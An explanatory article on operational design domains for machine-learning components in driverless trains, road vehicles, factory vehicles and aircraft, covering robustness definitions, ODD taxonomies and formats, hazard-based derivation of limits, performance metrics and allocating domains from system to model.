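# Operational design domains for machine-learning components, and how environmental conditions set robustness requirements

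## What is an operational design domain, and what does robustness mean within it?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which engineers design an automated system to work, including location, speed, weather and light. The term comes from automated driving, and engineers now also use it for trains, ships and farm robots. An ODD matters most for systems with machine-learning components, because nobody can tell from such a component's code how it will behave in conditions its developers never tested.

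Suppose a manufacturer installs the same neural network, which finds obstacles in camera images, on a driverless regional train and on a transport vehicle that never leaves a factory hall. On the train, the network must work in fog unless the railway makes some other arrangement for foggy days. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) notes that fog and heavy rain significantly affect the operational safety of a driverless train but are generally no concern for autonomous vehicles in controlled environments such as factory buildings. Whether a network is robust enough therefore depends on where it is used as well as on the network itself.

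### The ODD, the operational domain and the scenario

The usual definition of an ODD comes from *J3016* (2018), a vocabulary for driving automation published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a particular military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. The first version of the document used the term "driving mode" instead, which SAE later dropped as imprecise.

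A feature has exactly one ODD, which can include many variables, and the feature works as designed only when every variable is within its limits. The vehicle on the military base is outside its ODD at night even if it is driving at 10 mph. SAE treats the ODD as separate from its levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5 and describe how a human and a system divide the work of driving. Levels 1 to 4 have a limited ODD, and only level 5 has an unlimited one.

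SAE's *J3016* uses "vehicle" only for machines that carry people or goods on public streets, roads and highways, and explicitly excludes those that run only on rails. Neither vehicle in the comparison meets this definition. The definition of an ODD still works well enough for other machines, since nothing in it is specific to road vehicles, but the accompanying lists of road attributes need rewriting for each new field.

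The operational domain, by contrast, is the set of conditions that occur where the system is used, whether or not anyone designed the system for them. Because the ODD is a decision, it can leave out conditions that occur in the operational domain or include conditions that don't. If a train's manufacturer leaves fog out of the ODD, a railway line through a river valley will still have foggy mornings in November, and the operator will have to hold the train or find another way to run it. Conversely, a factory vehicle whose ODD includes fog has a capability that its owner may have paid for and will probably never use.

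A scenario is a sequence of scenes in which a vehicle and the things around it act. For example, a train running at 100 km/h through fog with 250 metres of visibility comes round a curve, and a person steps onto the track. The train's ODD might state only that visibility may fall to 200 metres and that speed may reach 120 km/h. Because an ODD describes the range of conditions but not what happens in them, a single ODD allows an enormous number of scenarios. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a standards association for vehicle development and testing, treats the types of scenario that a vehicle may meet as a function of its ODD. A low-speed shuttle on urban routes must handle cyclists, for instance, while a system for dry, divided motorways mostly does not. The ODD limits the types of scenario in this way only while the vehicle stays inside it.

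### Why nobody writes down what a learned component does

A learned component is the part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the processing that prepares its input and interprets its output. Schnitzer and colleagues work through the example of a track detector for a train. It receives a camera image and returns a mask of the same size, with a 1 for every pixel that shows track and a 0 for every other.

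Hand-written rules for this task, such as searching for two bright lines that converge towards the horizon, would soon fail on wet rails, on snow, at points and in shadow, so developers train a network on examples instead. They collect images and have people mark the track in each one. A training procedure then runs an image through the network, compares the output with the marks, and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. The result is a very long list of numbers, none of which is an explicit rule about a condition such as fog. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the international vocabulary standard for AI, similarly distinguishes "symbolic" AI, which follows explicitly defined rules, from "subsymbolic" AI, which encodes information implicitly from experience or raw data and produces outputs with a certain probability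 of error.

Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee a learned model will behave as intended in every operational situation, because developers do not set its parameters directly and people often cannot follow how the finished model reaches its decisions. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023) write in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* that traditional software ensures correct behaviour in every corner case, whereas a learned model rests on a data set that cannot cover them all. This overstates the reliability of traditional software, but an engineer can at least inspect a written rule and check what it does when visibility drops.

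An engineer has to test a learned component to find out how it behaves, and a test covers only a sample of the conditions it will meet. Suppose that fog is present for 2% of a train's running time and that a test set of 10,000 images has the same share. A network that fails on all 200 foggy images and no others scores 98%. If the testers collected their images in a dry summer without fog, the same network scores 100%. Both figures are correct for their test sets, but neither shows that the network fails in fog. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, therefore recommends that developers pair every accuracy figure with a test set that represents the conditions of expected use, which someone must first define.

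### Robustness "under any circumstances"

ISO/IEC 22989, as quoted by Schnitzer and colleagues, defines robustness as the ability of AI systems to maintain the level of performance that their developers intended "under any circumstances". A related standard on software quality left the circumstances just as open but replaced "ability" with "degree", a change that *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) interprets as a move towards measurement.

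No camera-based system meets the definition if it is taken literally, since mud can cover a lens completely and fog can hide everything beyond the buffers. Even SAE's level 5, with its unlimited ODD, makes an exception for conditions that a human driver could not manage, such as a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road. No test programme could confirm that a system meets the definition, because some circumstances would always remain untested. The phrase about what the developers intended may imply a limit, but the developers still have to write that limit down before anyone can check against it.

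In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) distinguish the "robustness of what", meaning the performance that has to stay stable, from the "robustness to what", meaning the changes in input that the system has to withstand. A tester also needs a tolerance, which is the largest acceptable drop in performance. Unless these are specified, they argue, a system that counts as robust in one context may not count as robust in another. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness but, as Tamponi and colleagues point out, supplies no metrics or thresholds.

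Some standards have moved towards narrower wording. The definition of robustness that NIST adopts uses the phrase "a variety of circumstances". ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft on the robustness of neural networks, defines the related idea of stability as invariant output under "specified perturbations", so somebody has to list the perturbations.

For a vehicle, the ODD is the natural source of that list. Schnitzer and colleagues regard measuring the overall robustness of an AI system as generally impractical, and consider it feasible once robustness means resistance to particular, well-defined conditions. For the track detector they arrive at these:

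- sensor noise
- adverse lighting
- dust, droplets or defects on the lens
- adverse weather
- partial occlusion, where one object hides part of another
- geometrical transformations of the image

Noise arises in the camera rather than the surroundings, so the list draws on the equipment specification as well as the ODD. For the factory vehicle, an engineer would probably keep noise and occlusion, consider dust carefully, and remove most of the weather conditions.

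In this working sense, robustness is a component's ability to keep its required performance as conditions vary over a stated range. NIST also counts appropriate behaviour in unanticipated uses as part of robustness, and asks that a system in an unexpected setting at least keep harm to people small. This is a serious objection to the narrower definition, because a component that passes every test inside its ODD may behave terribly just outside it. Safe systems do seem to need this broader robustness, but a component cannot be tested for it directly, since unexpected conditions cannot be listed in advance. A train's behaviour outside its ODD is therefore better treated as a requirement on the whole system, including its monitors and brakes, than as a score that one network has to reach.

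### Weather is not an adversary

Engineers also use "robustness" to mean resistance to attack. An attacker can make a network give a wrong answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice, or by placing a pattern in the scene. Natural variation, such as rain, low sun, dirt on the lens or sensor noise, is unintentional. The two require different methods because an attacker searches for the worst possible input, whereas engineers can use weather-station records to estimate how often fog will occur and how thick it will be.

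An operational design domain describes natural variation, while attacks belong to security analysis. In the train case, Schnitzer and colleagues set attacks aside because the system's risk analysis rated the likelihood of someone crafting images to hijack the train as negligible, and because researchers still dispute the technical benefit of hardening a model against such attacks. The risk rating is specific to that system and its potential attackers, so it does not automatically apply to other systems. Tamponi and colleagues, for example, call protection against attacks crucial for self-driving cars.

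### The safe.trAIn project

The train in the comparison comes from safe.trAIn, a German research project on the safe use of AI in driverless regional trains. When the project began, RailTarget's *Siemens and partners launch safe.trAIn research project on AI-based methodologies* reported that Siemens and 16 partners had a budget of €23 million, with a government subsidy. The project ended on 31 March 2025, according to its final report, *Safe.trAIn* (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025). The project mainly studied a function that detects obstacles on the track, which is the driver's job today.

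The project aimed at Grade of Automation 4 (GoA4), the highest grade on a scale that begins at 0 with manual driving on sight. Fraunhofer IKS, one of the research partners, explains in *Safe.trAIn* that a GoA4 train needs no staff on board to run it, though a control centre can intervene. At GoA3 an attendant still works the doors and can take over the driving. Klein and Zeller note in *safe.trAIn* that GoA4 operation already exists in closed environments such as metros, but that classical automation alone cannot deliver it in the complex surroundings where most trains run. A regional line is exposed to the weather, and people, animals and fallen trees can end up on the track.

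The project set out to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The ODD specifies the conditions of that use. Test results from clear days support a claim about clear days, so if the conditions are vague, it is unclear which evidence the argument needs. An assessor has to be able to follow the argument from the top claim through the assumptions to individual test results. Fraunhofer IKS lists a safety concept, metrics, a rail version of the ODD and a conceptual assessment by technical inspection bodies among the project's results. These results do not include approval of a train. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the train maker Alstom, still describes AI on railways as confined to functions that are not critical to safety.

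### Two scores for performance

"Required performance" must be stated as a number, and two scores are common in work on camera images. The first, intersection over union (IoU), suits components that label pixels, such as the track detector. It is the area marked by both the network and the human markers, divided by the area marked by either. If the track covers 40,000 pixels of an image and the network marks 36,000 pixels, 32,000 of them correctly, the union is 40,000 + 36,000 − 32,000 = 44,000 pixels and the IoU is 32,000 / 44,000, or about 0.73. A perfect mask scores 1. The main advantage of IoU is that a network can't score well just by labelling the background correctly. If the image has a million pixels, a network that marks nothing is right about 96% of them but has an IoU of 0.

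Mean intersection over union (mIoU) averages IoU values over images or over object classes. Suppose fog hides the far end of the track in a second image, and the network marks only 24,000 of the 40,000 track pixels, all of them correctly. The IoU for that image is 0.60, and the mean of the two images is about 0.66. The mean does not show which image was foggy. It also understates the loss, because distant track takes up few pixels but must be seen for a fast train to brake in time.

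The second score, mean average precision (mAP), suits components that draw boxes around objects. A box usually counts as correct if its IoU with the true box passes a threshold, often 0.5. The scorer ranks all boxes by the network's confidence and records, at each correct box, the share of boxes up to that point that are correct. Suppose the test images contain five people and the network draws four boxes, which in order of confidence are right, right, wrong and right. The shares at the correct boxes are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the two missed people add nothing, so the average precision in its simplest form is 2.75 / 5 = 0.55. The mAP is the mean of this value over classes such as people, vehicles and animals. Missed objects and false alarms both lower the mAP, but a missed person counts the same whether that person stands beside a platform or between the rails.

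## How is an operational design domain written down?

An ODD is written as a list of attributes, each with a unit and a permitted range, such as "visibility in metres, at least 200". Two engineers working from scratch will probably choose different attributes, and one of them may leave out fog. Standards bodies therefore publish taxonomies, which are ordered lists of the attributes to consider, and developers fill in the values for their own system.

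### The taxonomy for road vehicles

*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) sorts operating conditions into three groups. It is a British specification better known as PAS 1883, and later lists of conditions for both road and rail build on it.

- *Scenery* covers whatever stays in place, such as roads, junctions, tunnels and road works.
- *Environmental conditions* cover weather, particles in the air (including fog), light and radio connections.
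- *Dynamic elements* cover whatever can move, including pedestrians, animals, parked cars and the automated vehicle itself, whose speed is an attribute of the ODD.

Each group divides into finer attributes, usually down to something measurable. Environmental conditions include weather, which includes rainfall, which is specified as an intensity in millimetres per hour. Khastgir suggests calling rain light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100 and a cloudburst above that. Because rain can change within seconds and tens of metres, the specifier must also state the period and area that the figure covers. A one-minute average from a roadside gauge can miss a much heavier burst at the vehicle's location.

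For fog, PAS 1883 recommends using meteorological optical range, the length of air that cuts the beam of a standard lamp to 5% of its original strength. Khastgir notes that visibility applies directly only to sensors that use visible light, so a visibility limit is much more informative about a camera than about a radar. Lighting counts as day above 2,000 lux, night below 1 lux, and low ambient light in between.

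A developer can stop at any level of the tree, but listing a heading includes everything beneath it. An ODD that lists only "rainfall: yes" therefore includes cloudbursts. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft of the international standard that followed, gives the example of a system that can handle only light rain. Its developer has to write down the limit of 2.5 mm/h.

Attributes also depend on one another. A vehicle might be allowed 70 mph on a dry day but only 40 mph in rain. Khastgir points out that a checklist with one row per attribute may not capture such a rule, whereas a structured sentence can: "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]." But sentences can introduce errors, and the sample ODDs in PAS 1883 contain two. The checklist for a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park allows snow and standing water only at small depths, but the text version of the same ODD allows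 both and omits the depth limit. Another sample allows curves with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m, which is two millimetres. The intended limit was presumably a radius of more than 500 metres.

PAS 1883 did not specify a format for ODDs. The full international standard, ISO 34503, published as ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), sets requirements for both the format and the taxonomy, and keeps the same three groups. Its draft called for an objective measurement of every attribute and let developers add durations, such as a limit of two minutes of heavy rain. The draft also distinguished the ODD from the "current operational domain", the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. A system has to compare the two to detect that it is about to leave its ODD.

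### What changes for a railway

Trains have no lanes, cannot swerve and usually run under a signalling system, so not every attribute in the road taxonomy applies to them. In *A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations*, Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon (2024) went through that taxonomy and decided which attributes to keep for railways.

| Road taxonomy | Karlsruhe rail framework |
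|---|---|
| Wind, rain, snow | Kept, with the same bands |
| Fog, dust, smoke | Kept |
| Lanes | Redesigned as rails: gauge, clearance, sleepers, track bed, neighbouring tracks, colour of the rail |
| Roundabouts and crossroads | Redesigned as switches and crossings |
| Radio connections | Extended to include train control systems and railway radio |
| Edge of the road | Dropped, because a train cannot drift off its track |
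| No equivalent | Added: stations, accidents, hail, humidity, operating tasks |

Some of these details matter because they affect what a camera records. Rails are usually the colour of steel or rust, but some are white to limit heating, and a track detector trained only on bare steel could easily miss them. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon include the track bed because an unfamiliar surface can distort the sensor data, and humidity because it affects braking. They also present temperature as their own addition, although the ISO draft already had a clause on outside air temperature.

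The framework separates closed networks, such as a metro with no crossings, from open ones, such as a regional line. Under Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon's definition of a railway ODD, nobody may transfer a system to a related field of use without testing it there first, so years of good service on a metro would not qualify it for a regional line.

Their largest change is a fourth top-level group, operational conditions, which lists tasks beyond driving, such as supervising the doors, shunting, talking to the dispatcher and diagnosing faults. The aim is reasonable, because an operator should not use a system built for driving between stations to shunt wagons in a yard. But the other three groups describe the circumstances in which the system performs its tasks, not the tasks themselves. SAE's definition already gives each feature its own ODD, so a developer could write one ODD for driving and another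 for shunting without mixing tasks and conditions.

The German standards institute, DIN, has kept to three groups. Its *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (DIN DKE SPEC 99004, May 2025) provides a taxonomy for fully automated rail vehicles that draws on the one for cars. It also places the ODD in a life cycle that, according to its table of contents, runs from the operational concept through risk analysis, the choice of attributes, the balancing of data and testing to monitoring in service. A project therefore keeps revising its ODD, and a change to one attribute may require new data and new tests.

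The document covers less than its title suggests. It gives no ODD for any particular route. DIN also excludes the ODD requirements needed for safety functions, such as detecting people in a hazardous area, although one of the document's three worked use cases is obstacle detection. A team building an obstacle detector for a driverless train can therefore use the document's vocabulary, but must justify elsewhere which attributes and limits are needed for safety. The document also reflects less consensus than a full standard, because DIN does not require all interested parties to take part in developing such specifications.

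### Statements that a computer can check

ASAM describes ISO 34503 as using structured natural language intended for human readers. That works for a contract or a meeting, but a test team with 50,000 recorded scenes would have to compare each scene with the text by hand.

ASAM's OpenODD format records the same information, mainly for computers to read. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0, the current version, on 3 April 2025. The format defines a data model for taxonomies and for rules that include or exclude conditions. Developers can write an ODD in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), as a spreadsheet, or in ASAM's scenario description language, and convert between these forms. If the ODD and the test scenarios are in the same language, a program can sort the scenarios into those inside the ODD and those outside. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports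 that a Volkswagen engineer presented an implementation at an ASAM seminar in 2026, so the format has at least one large user.

The earlier concept paper from ASAM explains the reasoning behind the format. A number must have a unit unless it is a ratio, and every situation must be either inside or outside the ODD. The writer must also choose how to treat conditions the ODD doesn't mention. Permissive mode allows them, so a blank ODD allows everything in the taxonomy, while restrictive mode forbids them, so a blank ODD allows nothing. Restrictive mode seems much better for a safety case, because a forgotten attribute then stops the vehicle instead of letting it drive on, but this only works if the taxonomy contains the attribute.

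*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns the ISO 34503 taxonomy into a template written in Pkl, a language Apple developed for configuration files. Every attribute in the template has a type and, where it makes sense, a range and a default. Lane width, for instance, must be a number between 2.7 and 3.2 metres and defaults to 2.7. The direction of travel has no default, so the ODD is incomplete until the developer specifies it. The developer fills in the template for a particular vehicle, and the software automatically checks the values and can export the ODD as YAML or other common formats.

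A range check on curve radius would have caught the two-millimetre curve in PAS 1883, but a range check on visibility would not catch a limit of 200 metres that should have been 400, because both values are valid.

Skoglund and colleagues also want each statement in an ODD to be traceable. Following ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, they ask for a unique identifier, a status, an owner, and links back to the source requirement and forward to whatever depends on the statement. If someone lowers a visibility limit from 400 metres to 200, an assessor can find out who changed it, why, and which tests the team has to repeat.

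### From a hazard to an attribute

A developer can use a taxonomy to record fog as a condition, but not to determine whether fog matters for a particular system or how much is too much. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, answer both questions for automated valet parking, where the driver leaves the car at a drop-off point and it parks itself. A learned component detects obstacles, and an emergency brake acts on its output. The safety requirement is that the moving car must not hit a pedestrian. Their derivation has five steps.

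1. **Ability graph.** The analysts draw the car's abilities, from planning a path down to detecting an obstacle, and connect each ability to the ones it relies on. Detecting an obstacle depends on weather, the angle of the sun, illumination and the layout of the site. These are still only headings from the taxonomy.
2. **Hazard.** They name a dangerous failure, here that the car does not adequately detect an object. They then list the events that lead to it (an object is present, and the car has to detect it) and the events that follow from it (the car brakes, and may collide).
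3. **Fault tree.** They put the hazard at the top of a diagram and its causes underneath. An AND gate means that all the causes must occur together, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. They treat each cause in the same way until they reach events that need no further breakdown.
4. **Attributes.** For each of these basic events they record the operating conditions that affect it. Detection brings in rain, fog, snow, light, sun angle, speed and the curvature of the road. Braking brings in speed again, and whether the surface is wet, sandy or covered in snow.
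5. **Boundaries.** They give every attribute a unit and divide its values into bands.

The fourth step shows the main advantage of starting from a hazard. A team that studied only the camera would probably never have listed sand on the ground, which hardly affects detection but lengthens the braking distance. The tree also shows why each attribute is listed, since anyone can follow it from "fog" up to the collision that fog might help cause.

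The boundaries are less convincing. These are the study's bands for three of the attributes, with the two darkest bands for light left out:

| Attribute | Unit | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility in metres | Severity 1: 1,610 and above; severity 2: 805 to 1,610; severity 3: 244 to 805; severity 4: 60 to 244; severity 5: below 60 |
| Rain | cm per hour | Light: below 0.25; moderate: 0.25 to 0.77; heavy: 0.77 and above |
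| Ambient light | Lux | Sunlight: 107.527 and above; very dark day: 10.8 to 107.527; twilight: 0.0011 to 10.8 |

The bands cover every possible value, so they limit nothing until someone decides which of them the car may drive in. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance align the bands with a general best-practice guide for automated vehicles, and the fog limits are evidently conversions of one mile, half a mile, 800 feet and about 200 feet. None of these distances relates to parking. A car at 30 km/h, with a reaction time of one second and firm braking, stops in roughly 14 metres, so the four better fog bands make almost no difference to it. The worst band includes both visibility of 50 metres, which is harmless at that speed, and visibility of 5 metres, which is not. The hazard analysis justifies including fog as an attribute, but not the figure of 60 metres.

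The rain bands agree with PAS 1883 almost exactly, since 0.25 cm is 2.5 mm. The light bands differ: 500 lux, the brightness of a well-lit office, is low ambient light under PAS 1883 but sunlight in the parking study. Direct sunlight is around 100,000 lux, so the figure of 107.527 may be 107,527 with the comma misread as a decimal point. But that correction would extend the "very dark day" band up to full sun, so the bands would still need to be revised.

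### Boundaries learned from simulation

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose refining the first boundaries with data. They train a decision tree on records of simulated drives. This algorithm splits the records by one attribute at a time until each group is mostly safe or mostly unsafe. Each path through the tree gives a rule about what is inside the ODD. Unlike the first boundaries, these limits would reflect how the particular car behaves, but the paper's example rules show why nobody should adopt such limits without reading them first.

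Two of the rules apply when the car is driving faster than about 57 km/h in more than 1.84 cm of rain per hour, and both have the same conditions on sun angle and vehicle lighting. The situation is inside the ODD if visibility is 2,615 metres or less, and outside it if visibility is better. Taken literally, these rules allow the car to drive through a downpour in fog that cuts visibility to 20 metres, but require it to stop when the fog lifts.

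Other rules contradict each other. Under certain light and visibility conditions, one rule excludes every speed above about 44 km/h, while another includes speeds above 57 km/h if rain is at most 1.84 cm per hour. A car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain under those conditions is therefore both inside and outside the ODD. A single decision tree cannot produce this contradiction because each case follows exactly one path through it, so the printed rules are probably missing a condition.

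The visibility rules could have come from a misread variable. The simulation may have recorded fog as a density, where a larger number means thicker fog, and someone may then have read it as a distance. The rules could also have come from too little data. Suppose that only six simulated drives combined high speed, heavy rain and good visibility, and that in four of them a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked van. The tree would label good visibility as unsafe, although visibility had nothing to do with the collisions, because a decision tree uses whatever split best separates the records and doesn't account for the fact that seeing further normally helps.

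An expert should check whether each rule's limit points in a physically sensible direction, how many drives support it, and whether new simulations on either side of the limit confirm it. A surprising rule may be correct, but it needs an explanation before it goes into a safety case. For example, thin fog can soften the glare of a low sun, so a camera might do slightly worse on a very clear evening. Any later use of these attributes, such as the confidence score that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance compute while the car is driving, needs the same care.

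### Starting from the sensor

Engineers can also derive the weather limits in an ODD from what the sensor can do. Suppose a detector must recognise a person at 150 metres, and laboratory tests show it needs at least 20% of the person's original contrast against the background. In uniform fog, contrast falls by the same proportion with every metre, and visibility is the distance at which 5% remains. Contrast falls to 20% at ln 0.2 / ln 0.05, or about 0.54, of that distance, so the ODD must require a visibility of at least 150 / 0.54, or about 280 metres.

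Unlike the 244 metres in the parking study, this limit has a reason behind it, and it will change if the manufacturer fits a better camera. But it depends on a required distance of 150 metres, which has to come from the hazard rather than the camera. That distance depends on how fast the vehicle is going, how well it brakes, and what it might hit. Sensor characteristics also can't be used to set a limit on sand under the wheels. The two approaches work best together, with hazard analysis used to choose the attributes and required distances, and sensor data used to convert those distances into limits on the weather.

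### Two extracts compared

The following extracts use the same format for the driverless regional train and the factory vehicle. Their values are invented for illustration and are not based on a hazard analysis. Both use restrictive mode, so anything an extract does not list is outside the ODD.

| Attribute | Regional train | Indoor factory vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | One named line, open network | One named hall, marked lanes only |
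| Surface | Standard-gauge track, dry or wet | Level concrete, dry |
| Rainfall (mm/h, one-minute average) | 0 to 50 | 0 |
| Visibility (m) | 200 or more | 30 or more |
| Ambient light (lux) | 0 to 100,000 | 100 to 5,000 |
| Air temperature (°C) | −20 to 40 | 5 to 35 |
| Other moving objects | People, animals, trains, road vehicles at level crossings | People, forklift trucks, other factory vehicles |
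| Own speed (km/h) | 0 to 120 | 0 to 6 |
| Conditional rule | If visibility is below 1,000 m, speed is at most 40 km/h | If a loading door is open, keep at least 10 m away from it |

The conditional rule for the train matters more than any single row because, without it, the ODD would allow top speed at the lowest permitted visibility. The factory vehicle also has a visibility limit, but dust or steam would probably be the cause if visibility fell that low.

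Neither extract mentions snow. The omission is harmless for the factory vehicle, but it means that the train operator must stop the service whenever it snows, even lightly. The writer may not have intended this. In permissive mode, the same omission would have allowed the train to run in heavy snow.

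## How does a learned component get its own operational design domain?

The weather and light limits in the regional train's ODD apply to the whole train, so a developer can't yet use them to determine which conditions the obstacle-detection network must handle. Wet rails, for example, reduce grip when the train brakes but affect the network only because they shine. If the train carries a thermal camera for the night, the network that uses the ordinary camera may never have to work in the dark. Vibration in the camera mount can also blur the network's input, and the train's ODD doesn't mention it.

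DIN's rail specification, as cited by Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, ties an ODD to "a given AI system, or feature thereof". On a train, that could mean the whole obstacle detection system or a single network within it, so someone still has to divide the operating conditions among the parts.

### Allocation from system to model

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, propose a way to define an operational design domain for a learned component in an aircraft. Aerospace engineers already pass requirements down from a system to its subsystems and then to individual hardware and software items, refining them at each step. Kaakai and colleagues pass the permitted conditions down in the same way, so each layer has its own domain.

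Allocation starts from the system's domain, which specifies all foreseeable conditions in which the aircraft must fulfil its missions. Kaakai and colleagues call this the "operational domain", although it is a design document and so corresponds to a system's ODD in road and rail standards. Engineers allocate all or part of it to a subsystem, and then to a "machine-learning constituent", aviation's name for a learned component. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on a forthcoming standard, defines a constituent as one or more models plus the data processing they need, treated as a single entity for assurance. The last domain in the sequence covers only the model.

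A learned component and the model inside it need separate operational design domains because the processing around the model can reject an input or send it elsewhere. The component can therefore work in conditions that the model cannot handle.

Kaakai and colleagues describe the domain at every level with attributes of the environment, the aircraft's operation (such as altitude and pitch) and the system's health. Health attributes specify, for instance, whether a function must still work after a sensor fails. PAS 1883 has no health attributes, but they are useful for a learned component because a network trained only on images from an intact camera may do badly after a few pixels die.

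A component's domain can be the same as the system's, larger or smaller. Developers might make it larger for robustness. For example, if the train has to stop when visibility falls below 200 metres, testing the network down to 150 metres leaves a margin for an inaccurate visibility sensor. They might make it smaller because they lack data or because the task is infeasible in some conditions. Something else, such as another sensor, a conventional program or a person, then has to handle those conditions, or the system's ODD has to shrink.

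Kaakai and colleagues turn this into requirements. The model must not receive inputs from outside its domain, and the component around it must receive and process them instead. Likewise, the subsystem around the component must handle inputs from outside the component's domain. It can filter them out, or detect them and switch to an alternative function.

### The take-off example

An aircraft's flight envelope is the set of permitted combinations of altitude and speed. Kaakai and colleagues assign the take-off part of an envelope to a learned component, whose domain runs from −1,300 to 15,000 ft and from Mach 0 to 0.4, where the Mach number is the ratio of airspeed to the speed of sound. The negative altitudes are realistic because one airfield beside the Dead Sea lies more than 1,200 ft below sea level.

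In the example, there are too few data from take-offs below sea level to train a model. The model's domain therefore has the same range of speeds but starts at 0 ft. When an aircraft takes off beside the Dead Sea, the component has to detect the negative altitude and hand the task to something other than the model, perhaps a conventional program. The switch also needs a margin, because if an altimeter reads 60 ft too high, a switch set at exactly 0 ft will let the model handle a take-off at −40 ft.

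Kaakai and colleagues sort data into six categories, always relative to a particular domain:

- *Nominal* data are correct and lie in the interior of the domain.
- *Outliers* lie outside the domain.
- *Edge cases* lie on the boundary, with exactly one attribute at its limit.
- *Corner cases* have two or more attributes at their limits at once. A corner case is feasible if the function is meant to handle it. An infeasible one counts as an outlier.
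- *Inliers* are faulty data that an error, such as a wrong unit, has moved into the domain.
- *Novelties* lie inside the domain on every listed attribute but belong outside it because of an attribute that nobody listed, such as air temperature.

Under the formal definition, a corner case has "at least one" attribute at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case too. All the worked examples have two, so two is the sensible reading. "Edge case" is also narrower here than in work on self-driving cars, where it usually means a rare or strange situation.

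The same data point can fall into different categories for the model and for the component:

| Data point | For the model (0 ft and above) | For the component (−1,300 ft and above) |
|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.1 at 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal |
| Mach 0.4 at 0 ft | Corner case | Edge case |
| Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft | Outlier | Corner case |
| Mach 0.5 at −1,300 ft | Outlier | Outlier |

The third row matters most for testing. The model should never receive this point, so its output there is irrelevant, but the component must respond correctly when both attributes are at their limits. A test report of success on "all corner cases" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the level.

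Kaakai and colleagues draw the component's domain with five sides because one corner of the rectangle formed by the altitude and Mach ranges is infeasible. An aircraft can pass through 15,000 ft as it climbs, but it cannot be at Mach 0 there because no runway is that high.

Inliers are harder to detect than outliers. In the example, a scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 ft into 2,000 ft at Mach 0.35. A range check will not detect the error because 2,000 ft is an ordinary altitude, and the model may then produce a control value suited to 20,000 ft. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing the input with a dissimilar or independent one.

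The last row of the table comes from an unplanned gap. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so if the component is meant for them too, its domain should have extended to about Mach 0.5. The developers knew about the gap below sea level and could build an alternative for it, but they might discover the missing speeds only in service. Unless something checks the Mach number, the model will receive inputs unlike any in its training data. Kaakai and colleagues therefore want developers to analyse outliers found in operation and widen the domain if some belong inside it.

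### Where the aviation guidance stands

Kaakai and colleagues describe their approach as a cornerstone of a standard that SAE International's G-34 committee is writing with WG-114, a committee of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards. Kaakai co-chairs WG-114. The standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, is still a draft. Its target date has slipped from June 2026 in the August 2025 slides, to the third quarter in EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), to 31 December 2026 on the group's web page, *WG-114*.

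The delay is not surprising, since SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's open consultation that summer brought extensive further comments. The draft already has some regulatory weight, because EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, referred to it in a 2025 proposal on AI assurance. EASA has also put a third issue of its own concept paper on AI out for comment.

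According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue of the standard will cover only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to assurance level C. Aviation assurance levels run from A, the strictest, to E. A function whose failure would be catastrophic needs level A on a large passenger aircraft but may need only level C on many small ones, so the standard will be more useful for light aircraft than for the most critical functions of an airliner. EUROCAE plans to publish separate reports in June 2027 on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

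### From weather to pixels

In the take-off example, altitude and Mach number are both attributes of the domain and inputs to the model, so a few lines of code can check whether an input is inside the domain. A camera network receives a grid of numbers, not visibility in metres or rainfall in millimetres per hour, so engineers have to translate the weather limits into properties of an image. Kaakai and colleagues list brightness, contrast and blur as attributes for optical sensors. The list for an outdoor camera should probably also include the share of blocked pixels.

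| Condition outside | What the component receives | What else affects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Lower contrast | Distance to the object |
| Rain | Blocked pixels, local blur | Position of the camera, wipers |
| Dusk | Lower brightness, motion blur | Exposure time, speed, headlights |
| Low sun | Overexposed pixels | Direction of travel |

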